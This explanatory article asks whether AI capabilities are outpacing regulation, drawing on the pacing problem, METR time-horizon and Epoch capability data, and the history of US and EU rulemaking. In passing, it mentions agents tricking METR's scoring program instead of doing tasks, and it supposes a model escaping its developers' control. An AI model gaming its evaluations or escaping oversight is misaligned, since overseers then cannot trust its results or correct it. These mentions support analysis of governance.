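# Is AI development outpacing the institutions meant to govern it?

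## What does it mean to say that governance lags behind AI?

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, public authorities and voluntary commitments through which societies try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. A common complaint is that AI changes quickly while rules come slowly. This is an example of what scholars of law and technology call the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it.

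Perhaps the most authoritative statement that governance lags behind AI is in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote it with guidance from more than 100 experts, observe that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, whereas a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. They worry that AI can change before a rule takes effect. For example, some current rules require extra risk management for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers have since found that they can also make a model more capable after training, by letting it compute for longer over each answer. A training threshold does not count that extra computation, so a model may be more capable than its training figure suggests.

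The United Nations has taken up the theme. In July 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI was advancing faster than governments could measure or regulate it, as Stanciuc reported in *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (2026), and a UN scientific panel had reached much the same conclusion days earlier. (These are not quite separate witnesses. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report, also co-chairs the UN panel, according to Cailian Press (2026), a Chinese news service.)

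Experts on European policy mostly share the expectation. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a Policy Delphi, an anonymous survey of experts in several rounds that aims more to bring out disagreements about policy than to settle them. In April 2024 they wrote to 203 people in universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and nineteen the second, 29 people in all. Of the first-round respondents, 81% thought it likely or very likely that over the next ten years AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation. The rest were neutral about the likelihood, and 86% of respondents called this outcome undesirable.

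That 81% represents 18 of the 22 experts on the panel. Only two of the 22 worked in industry, and Ojanen and colleagues concede that the panel's make-up may have favoured faith in formal regulation. They asked about pace only in the first round, so the figure records initial opinions, not a consensus tested by discussion. The experts' comments also varied more than their scores. Respondent 7, an academic, called the lag of regulation behind innovation "an old argument and not universally true". On this view, a technology-neutral law, which governs uses and effects whatever the underlying technique, sets out values to which new products must conform, so it does not have to be updated for each product. Another expert pointed out that the EU's AI Act took years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed.

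Ojanen and colleagues also asked the panel to pick the three most important gaps in the EU's approach to AI. Only five people, or 23%, chose the pace of technology, while twelve chose the concentration of power in the largest American AI companies. So although most of the panel expected governments to fall behind, most did not consider this one of the most important gaps to fix.

### Where the idea comes from

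The older root of the claim is a problem of knowledge and control more than speed. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easy to steer early on, when its effects are unknown, but hard to steer by the time they are known. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have them and be able to change it, and that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 anyone could have altered its design cheaply, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the harms, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

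A faster legislature would solve only part of this problem. A parliament able to pass laws overnight in 1908 would not have known to pass one against leaded petrol. Speed helps later, once the harm is visible and each year of delay makes the technology more entrenched.

Collingridge still thought control was possible. He advised people to keep several technical options open and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, in which mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but engage with little of the rest of his work. Making decisions easy to correct costs money, however, and Croy argues that nobody can decide how much to spend without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said was unavailable. Croy's own answer is that predictability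 is a matter of degree. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. The same presumably applies to AI, since some effects of the next model can be guessed from the last one.

Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) made speed central to the debate with their collection *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*. They argued that technology was accelerating, citing mainly the exponential growth in computing power and in knowledge of biology. Marchant also argued that the law was getting slower, because legislatures, agencies and courts all took longer to react than they had some decades before. If both claims are right, the gap widens even when each institution does its job as well as it ever did.

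One of Marchant's examples fits the thesis less well than it first appears to. The US Congress tied the requirements for cleaning up polluted air to a fixed ozone standard, even though the same statute ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Sooner or later, the requirements would make no sense. The problem was a lack of foresight rather than the speed of change, since Congress had scheduled the updates itself, and quicker lawmaking would not necessarily solve it.

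Bengio and colleagues describe a third form of the problem, the evidence dilemma, in which governments must choose between acting on AI risks before the evidence is strong and waiting until it may be too late. It resembles Collingridge's dilemma but puts more weight on the risks of acting early. A government that acts on weak evidence may entrench a measure that is ineffective or harmful, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues say evidence is scarce mainly because researchers cannot yet reliably predict what a new model will do or explain why it does it, and because developers keep much of what they know about their own systems to themselves. Because the systems keep changing, some of the evidence gained by waiting will describe models that people have already stopped using.

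### Three speeds

"AI is moving faster than the rules" can mean several things, because at least three speeds are involved. The first is how fast capabilities improve, especially those of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The second is how fast diffusion happens, meaning the spread of a technology into actual use across an economy. The third is how fast institutions respond.

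People who seem to agree that governance lags behind AI are often comparing different things. Bengio and colleagues compare AI capabilities with legislation. Respondent 6 in the Delphi study, a policymaker, said that the *uptake* of AI was outrunning "our capacity to understand its impacts", which compares adoption with knowledge. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) compares the deployment of robots and other machines that act in the physical world with their governance. Liu acknowledges that deployment may be slower than the models' capabilities suggest, because the machines need capital, safety certificates and rebuilt workplaces.

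Whether governance lags behind AI can depend on the risk, because some risks grow as more people use AI and others grow as it becomes more capable. By early 2026, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, but adoption probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A regulator in a country with low adoption may have time to prepare for AI in hiring or lending but no time to prepare for a model that helps a novice build a biological weapon, because that danger does not depend on most people or firms using the model.

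The gap between AI and governance also can't be calculated by subtraction, because capability growth is measured in test scores or task lengths, diffusion in numbers of users, and lawmaking in years. But we can estimate how much AI advances while a rule is being made. The UN panel estimated that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, if a law took three years to make, the complexity would double between five and nine times in the meantime. That is only a measure of how far AI could advance, and its effect on a rule depends on how the rule is written. A rule against using AI to defraud pensioners would fit just as well after nine doublings, but a rule with a number in it may not.

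The lag in governance is still mostly unmeasured. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) coins the term "governance latency" for the delay between when a structural problem emerges and when institutions can respond to it, but leaves measuring it to future research.

### The parts of regulatory lag

Regulatory lag is the time between a new capability or harm and an enforced rule that addresses it. It has four parts:

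- the time to notice that something has changed;
- the time to enact a rule;
- the time until the rule applies;
- the time until somebody enforces it.

The EU's AI Act shows why the distinction matters. Judged by adoption, the EU had responded by June 2024. But Liu notes that, under the Act as amended in 2026, the main requirements for many of the uses it classes as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. That is three and a half years after adoption, and enforcement comes later still.

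Each part of the lag needs a different remedy. Better monitoring shortens the time it takes to notice a problem, but it doesn't help a regulator with no staff. When the Delphi panel was asked in the second round what would keep the AI Act fit for new developments, 84% rated resources for enforcement as important, a higher share than for any other option, including a technology-neutral definition of AI. Several respondents complained that the authorities had hardly enforced existing data protection law against ChatGPT. If they were right, that lag was in enforcement, since the law already existed.

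The length of the lag also depends on what counts as a rule. Legislation is binding law that a parliament or similar body passes. A technical standard is a detailed specification, usually from a specialised standards body, of how to build, test or manage something; following it is generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Soft law, which can appear quickly, covers codes, guidelines and voluntary commitments that set expectations but that nobody can directly enforce in court. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve AI companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most advanced models, at a time when most such risk management was still voluntary. The lag is much shorter if those frameworks count as rules than if only enforced rules do.

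Liu counts a response as ending the lag only if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, starts a funded support scheme or delivers material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Liu also cautions that officials may react promptly to every deployment they can see and still lag badly if they see only a small share of deployments.

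### What would count as evidence

The claim that governance lags behind AI is almost impossible to refute when stated loosely, because some law will always be older than some product. A testable version is that, for a specific risk, an enforced rule comes so long after the risk appears that it misses its target or arrives after serious damage. Evidence for this would include rules that are out of date on the day they take effect and harms that mount while a known problem awaits enforcement. Marchant and colleagues make the stronger claim that the gap is growing, which would require evidence that lags are lengthening over time relative to the pace of the technology.

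The claim that governance lags would be weaker if older, general law already covered the new product, or if a rule took effect before many people were using what it governs. Cases where officials had the knowledge and powers to act but chose not to are subtler counter-evidence. The delay looks the same as lag, but a faster procedure would not have changed the outcome. Critics of the whole idea emphasize these cases.

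Even a well-documented gap in speed does not establish harm. Liu treats lag as a "risk multiplier" that injures nobody by itself but affects whether institutions catch other harms before they become entrenched. The historical record is also better than Collingridge's dilemma predicts. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, tests the dilemma against some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control usually came late but then caught up. Millions of dirty cars were on the road, for example, before anyone began to clean them up. Control caught up most readily where the mechanism of harm was familiar, even if the machine was new, since a new engine still emits pollutants that chemists understand. Nuclear power and aviation were harder to analyse, but a fairly small number of competent operators could build in many layers of precaution.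 The slow and bitter cases were mostly those in which scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm, such as the destruction of the ozone layer by chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans. On this evidence, an unfamiliar mechanism of harm predicts difficulty in regulating better than a new technology does.

Late control counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. The same article also lists AI among "weakly defined" technologies, for which one name covers many capabilities with quite different risks, and attempts at control easily target the wrong thing. Fraud with cloned voices works through a familiar mechanism, and a late rule could still reduce it. But if a model escaped its developers' control, there would be no second chance to control it, so a lag of even a few months might matter.

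## How fast are AI capabilities improving, and is the pace rising?

Most AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, soon stop being useful for measuring progress because the best models solve nearly all of the problems. To track progress over many years, researchers need a scale that works for both the weak models of 2019 and the strong ones of today. The best known is the time horizon, introduced in 2025 by the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research). It is the length of task that researchers predict an AI agent (a model plus software that lets it use tools and work through many steps) will complete a given share of the time, usually half. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs.

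### How METR measures a time horizon

For the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take people seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples, takes about an hour. Making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

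METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of these tasks and timed them, collecting more than 800 attempts that totaled 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs 120, the task counts as 60 minutes long. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, generally with the same instructions. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent gets six runs at each task. Software scores the runs, and staff check suspicious ones to see whether the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

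For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the length of a task into a probability of success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians who reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it like this:

$$\log\left(\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}\right)=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here $t$ is the time a human needs for a task, $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of success, $\alpha$ reflects the agent's ability, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. At a 50% chance, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is $t=2^{\alpha/\beta}$. At 80%, the odds are four to one and their logarithm is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is $t=2^{(\alpha-1.39)/\beta}$.

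With time measured in minutes, an invented agent with $\alpha=3.6$ and $\beta=0.6$ has a 50% horizon of $2^6$, or 64 minutes. Its 80% horizon is about 13 minutes, roughly a fifth as long, and Kwa and colleagues found the same ratio for real models. On the curve, the agent's chance of completing a 256-minute task is 23%.

Now suppose its successor has $\alpha=4.2$ and the same $\beta$. The 50% horizon doubles to 128 minutes, but the chance of success on a 64-minute task rises only from 50% to 65%. Someone assigning hour-long jobs would notice a much smaller improvement than "twice the horizon" suggests.

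A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds, on average, at about half of the tasks that take people two hours. It does not measure how long the agent can work unattended, and METR finds that agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Because the horizon reflects an average over many tasks, an agent's chances on two tasks of the same length may differ enormously. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

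The logistic curve is mostly a convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and compared the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with the time humans need. Both curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons. But the horizons depended on the choice of puzzles and human baseline, so they describe a model's performance on one set of problems, not a fixed property of the model.

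### From seven months to under four

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025. They estimated each model's 50% horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months, reaching around 50 minutes with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They suspected that growth had sped up in 2024 but had too few models to be sure.

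In January 2026 METR published a revised version with 228 tasks, after adding 73, removing 15 and altering 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to new software, which changed the scores only slightly. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was now 131 days, a little over four months.

It is tempting to conclude that the doubling time fell from seven months to four between the two publications. METR's own comparison does not support that:

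| Models included in the trend | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the revised trend from 2019 uses their original scores. The doubling time shrinks down each column as older models drop out, which is real evidence that recent progress has been faster. It also shrinks across the middle row, but only because METR changed the tasks. Each effect accounts for about half of the difference between "seven months" and "131 days".

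The new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered the scores of old models and raised those of some new ones. The score for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

The latest estimate of the doubling time is shorter again, at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, down from 131 days in January (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026). METR had changed the tasks again, adding some that would take people far longer than any in the earlier suite and others that were more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The drop is weak evidence of a further speed-up, because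 the tasks changed and because 110 days was already within the January estimate's margin of error of 107 to 161 days.

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in annual growth. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold.

### How much the thin data matter

The weakest part of the measurement is at the top, where the newest models are. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the others. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows what this does to the results. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 hours to 66. Cotra took this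 as a sign that the forecast had been much too cautious, but did not take the 12 hours literally, since the model had solved nearly everything in the suite and the few very long tasks often had guessed human times. (METR later attached a warning to all its measurements above 16 hours.)

An interval that wide affects the trend less than the individual points, because an error that stretches every task by the same factor cancels out. If METR's human times were all double their true length, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would not change.

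The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the trend depends on METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. METR averages only the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler allowed for failed attempts, tasks that few people tried, and guessed times. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger professionals. That would make long tasks look shorter than they are, with an error that grows with task length, so the true growth would probably be faster than the measured growth.

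For somebody planning a law, the uncertainty about the model's horizon matters less than its size suggests. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February 2026, it will reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in about April 2027. The date would be July 2026 starting from the top of the confidence interval and August 2027 starting from the bottom. A twelvefold range in the starting horizon therefore becomes a thirteen-month range in the date. The assumed growth rate matters more. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the slower trend and expected the same milestone between late 2028 and early 2031.

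The trend is not guaranteed to continue. METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and because METR has seen no sign of growth slowing since. That is a reason to expect the next few doublings, but it is rather weak evidence that there will be ten.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the missing unit

The time horizon comes from a couple of hundred tasks in a few technical fields. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built by the research institute Epoch AI, covers a wider range of tasks by combining many benchmarks into one score. Both draw on item response theory, a technique from educational testing that uses students' answers to estimate their ability and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a version of this technique for a related index of mathematics.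 In that version, a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty, multiplied by a number for how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model can earn a high score without taking every test, as long as the tests it took link it to the others.

The units of the ECI are arbitrary, like those of an IQ test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gain would take about four months.

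Fable 5.2 scores 24 points above GPT-5, which scored 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The larger gain in points is sure to be the larger improvement only if a point means the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius means the same amount of warming at any temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property. Every measure tracks something related to capability but not identical to it, and the relation may be badly distorted, so a small step in a benchmark score could reflect a huge change in what a model can do, or hardly any change. If Lewis is right, claims that "AI is improving exponentially" or "AI is hitting a wall" describe trends in scores on a particular measure, which may differ from the trend in capability.

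The time horizon only partly escapes this objection, even though it is measured in a real unit, minutes. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that it mostly does, except between about two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for an AI than shorter ones. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look identical on METR's chart. This may also help explain why GPT-4's horizon changed so much when METR changed the tasks, since in the two-to-30-minute range a slight change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way.

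Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis does not overturn the exponential trend, and they do not dispute it. The method does not produce the trend, because release dates play no part in fitting the curves. When they plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon, the rescaled result almost matched METR's original chart. They worry mainly about the future, because nobody knows whether tasks of 100 or 1,000 hours will keep getting harder for AI at the same steady rate. Another range where longer tasks are barely harder would make horizons jump without much change in the models.

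The missing unit matters most for the claim that progress is accelerating. That claim needs an even scale, because stretching the upper part of a scale bends a straight line into a rising curve. A regulator who wants to know when models will first manage a given kind of cyberattack needs tests of that attack and a date, and for this the scale only has to rank models in the right order. "The horizon doubled in four months" is also meaningful without an even scale, because it describes how long the tasks take people.

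### Epoch's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, Epoch's index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. A steady doubling time is a straight line on a log scale, so the horizon would count as accelerating only if its doubling time shrank.

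Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which represents a constant rate of progress. Others bent upwards gently or steeply, and the most extreme, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a definite date. Another used two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models, which became common after late 2024, work through a problem in a long series of written steps before they answer.

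A flexible curve can always be made to fit its own data closely, so Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to only the early AI models, scored its predictions for later ones, then added the next model to the data and repeated the process. It chose in advance to give most weight to predictions over the following six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a burst of frequent releases can look like fast progress, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

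On three of the four measures, other candidates predicted better than the single straight line. The best across those three was the two-line candidate, in which reasoning models arrived with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on any one measure, several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. The distinction matters for lawmakers because a legislature can plan around a single increase in speed, but if the doubling time keeps shrinking, any fixed timetable for making rules will eventually be too slow.

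Lewis's objection applies fully here, since any one of these scales might be stretched at the top. It is less likely that three scales built in different ways are all stretched at the level models had reached when reasoning models appeared. The scales are not fully independent, because all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, but the coincidence would still need an explanation. A real acceleration would also have an obvious cause. Developers were scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success, and they were letting models compute for longer on each answer.

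The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained much for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. WeirdML may therefore be a real exception, or there may be too little data to show an acceleration.

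Epoch's data stop in the spring of 2026. In November, Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier ECI trend. That month, METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, though METR was unsure why, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Both findings fit the view that the pace is still rising, but one model's score and one company's index are not enough to establish it.

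### Clean tasks and messy ones

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as writing code that must pass tests. These tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. Developers have therefore focused most on the kind of work that benchmarks measure, and both METR and Epoch warn against treating the results as a measure of general progress.

METR designs its tasks to come with full instructions and a clear criterion of success, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and on knowing how a particular organisation does things. Kwa and colleagues compared agents with people on a few real repairs to METR's own code and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An agent with a two-hour horizon is thus comparable to a newcomer working for two hours on a task that an expert in the code might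 finish in ten minutes. Naam (2026) points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest still shorter horizons on their employees' real tasks.

Kwa and colleagues examined whether AI agents improve more slowly on messy tasks or only perform worse on them. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether resources are limited. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. METR later found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though with very different horizons. This is decent evidence that progress carries over to somewhat messier work, but it is limited because software could score even the messier half of the original tasks.

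In some fields, a time horizon means little because the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of whether an AI will succeed. METR found this when it tried the measure on questions about videos, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

The November update also covered work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reported. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These ratings don't give a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

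The evidence is therefore strong that AI is improving fast, and at a rising pace, in programming, mathematics and similar technical work with checkable answers. A doubling time of about four months is a reasonable estimate for this work, and growth has very probably been faster since 2024 than before. Regulators worried about AI-assisted hacking should take that figure seriously, because cybersecurity is among METR's main task types and software can often verify whether an attack worked. Those writing rules for AI that advises patients or assesses job applicants can't assume it applies, because that work depends more on judgment, and nobody has yet measured how fast models are improving at that.

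## How long does regulation usually take, and did it lag behind earlier technologies?

The US Congress usually writes broad statutes and leaves federal agencies to fill in the details. An agency drafts a rule, publishes it for public comment and then issues a final version, which binds companies much as a statute does. So after Congress passes a law on a new technology, there is often a second wait while an agency works out exactly what companies must do.

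### Four years for an American rule, twenty months for a European law

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, tried to measure that second wait in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). The agencies had so little data on their own speed that GAO used case studies. It randomly selected 16 significant rules issued between January 2006 and May 2008, four from each of four agencies. These rules took just over four years on average from the start of work to the final rule. The average was just over one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, just over three at the Department of Transportation, five and a half at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and seven at the Food and Drug Administration.

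Two very slow Food and Drug Administration rules pull the average up. One, on the labelling that tells doctors how to prescribe a drug, took nearly 14 years, and the other, on dietary supplements, took more than ten. The median was about three years and five months. At the other extreme, an SEC rule on online forums for shareholders took eight months.

Rules for new technology did not always take long. The Department of Transportation wrote its requirements for private human space flight in under two years, long before any American company flew a paying passenger to space, though Congress had limited how far the rules could go to protect passengers. A rule's size explained little about how long it took, since some lesser rules took as long as major ones. Officials told GAO that complex subjects and extra rounds of review slowed rules down, and that a rule could stall when managers' priorities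 changed. A deadline from Congress or a court could speed one up.

GAO warned that its sample does not represent all agencies or rules. The starting dates are the agencies' best estimates, and staff had sometimes worked on a problem for years before the official start. Four years is therefore a rough estimate, and perhaps low for rules of this importance. It also excludes the time it took for someone to notice the problem and for Congress to give the agency its powers.

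The European Union has better figures because its laws have a clear starting point, the European Commission's proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must then agree on a text. According to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, the 415 laws completed in the 2019–2024 term took an average of 20 months from proposal to signature. Without the urgent ones, which mostly dealt with Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, the average was 24 months, compared with about 38 for the AI Act.

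Most EU laws pass at first reading, the earliest stage at which the Parliament and the Council can agree, and these took an average of 17 months. Those that went to a second reading averaged 39 months. The averages cover only finished laws, so they exclude stalled proposals such as a reform of social security rules that the Commission proposed in 2016 and that had still not passed in 2024.

Ordinary European lawmaking may have slowed by about two months in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) found that first-reading laws took an average of 17 months in that term, compared with 18 in the previous one. But the Parliament used its urgent procedure for dozens of laws in 2019–2024, and for only three towards the end of the previous term. Without the urgent laws, the 2019–2024 average was 20 months. Second-reading laws took an average of 39 months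 in both terms.

### Has American rule-making seized up?

Many American legal scholars believe that federal rule-making has become far slower, a change they call ossification. The usual explanation is that since about the 1970s, courts, presidents and Congress have required agencies to analyse costs, answer comments and defend every choice before a judge. This would support the first half of Marchant and colleagues' 2011 argument that law is slowing down while technology speeds up. Kaal's *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law's Diminishing Capacity* repeats both claims and reports some consensus that heavier burdens on agencies caused a "remarkable slowdown".

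Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked whether the slowdown had happened. They collected the 2,718 final rules that the Department of the Interior, which manages federal land and wildlife, put through public comment between 1950 and 1990, and timed each one from published draft to final version.

Rulemaking slowed after 1975. Up to then, the department finished about 90% of its rules within a year of the draft. Afterward it finished only 65% within a year and took about two years to reach 90%. But it also issued over 50% more rules a year than before, and it completed almost the same share of the drafts it published, 88% compared with 89%. Only 17 rules took five years or more, although Thomas McGarity, whose 1992 article made ossification a standard topic, had suggested that five years might be the average.

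Some of the extra time may have been well spent. The average final rule from the National Park Service, part of the same department, grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because officials had begun to answer the public's objections. In one 1959 rule, officials addressed public comments in a single sentence, without saying whether anyone had commented.

Yackee and Yackee (2010) used data from all active federal rule-writing agencies between 1983 and 2006 in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* and concluded that agencies could still issue many rules fairly quickly. Procedural requirements even seemed to speed rules up, although the effect might fade or reverse for drafts that had been waiting a long time.

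Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, objected that the Interior study counts only the time after a draft rule is published. Judges strike down final rules that the published draft did not foreshadow, so agencies have to do most of their work before publishing it. Wendy Wagner and two colleagues had found that 90 EPA rules took an average of four years before the draft and one and a half after it. Pierce scaled up the Interior figures in the same proportion and estimated that most of the department's rules had taken six to eight years.

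Pierce is right about the missing time but probably overestimates it. The estimate applies the EPA's ratio to a wait of two years after the draft, but the department finished most of its rules within one year of the draft. With a one-year wait, the total would be less than four years. The ratio was also lower in GAO's 16 rules, at about 1.6 years before the draft for every year after it. And a rule about park signs may not need as much preparation as one about toxic air pollution.

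Pierce's other main objection, which is stronger, is that ossification affects only the hundred or so rules a year with high economic stakes, and that thousands of routine rules reveal little about those. The Interior data offer some support. Even after 1975, the department's wildlife agency finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year of the draft, but it did so for fewer than 60% of its rules on endangered species, which are more contentious and need more science. A serious rule on AI would probably be contentious too. But Pierce concedes that nobody has timed a large sample of high-stakes rules, so the belief that they have become much slower rests mostly on studies of one or a few rules at a time.

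Single cases are also poor evidence about causes. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) points out that a rule apparently stuck in White House review may actually be held up by disagreement within the agency. Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong looked at 150 EPA rules in 1992 and found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

### Five older technologies

Studies of rule-making count only the time after an agency or legislature has started work, so they leave out the earlier part of the lag. For each of five well-known cases, the table gives the lag from the invention or discovery and from the first death or public warning.

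| Technology | Invention or discovery | First death or public warning | First major rule | Years from invention | Years from death or warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1886, Benz's motor car | 1899, first recorded US road death | 1966, US federal safety law | 80 | 67 |
| Aviation | 1903, the Wright brothers' flight | 1908, first death in a powered aeroplane crash | 1926, US Air Commerce Act | 23 | 18 |
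| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1928, invention of CFCs | 1974, chemists warn of ozone loss | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 59 | 13 |
| Nuclear energy | 1938, discovery of fission | 1945, bombing of Hiroshima | 1946, US Atomic Energy Act | 8 | 1 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1972, first spliced DNA | 1974, scientists call for a moratorium | 1976, US research guidelines | 4 | 2 |

(CFCs, or chlorofluorocarbons, are the chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists splice together from different organisms.)

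State ownership probably explains most of the speed of nuclear regulation. The US government had built the bomb itself, in secret, so there was no private industry to oppose the Atomic Energy Act. Congress was mainly deciding which officials would run something the state already owned. International control was much harder. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for an international atomic authority, failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of scholarship comparing AI with nuclear technology, argues that a new technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically viable, even though most of them fail.

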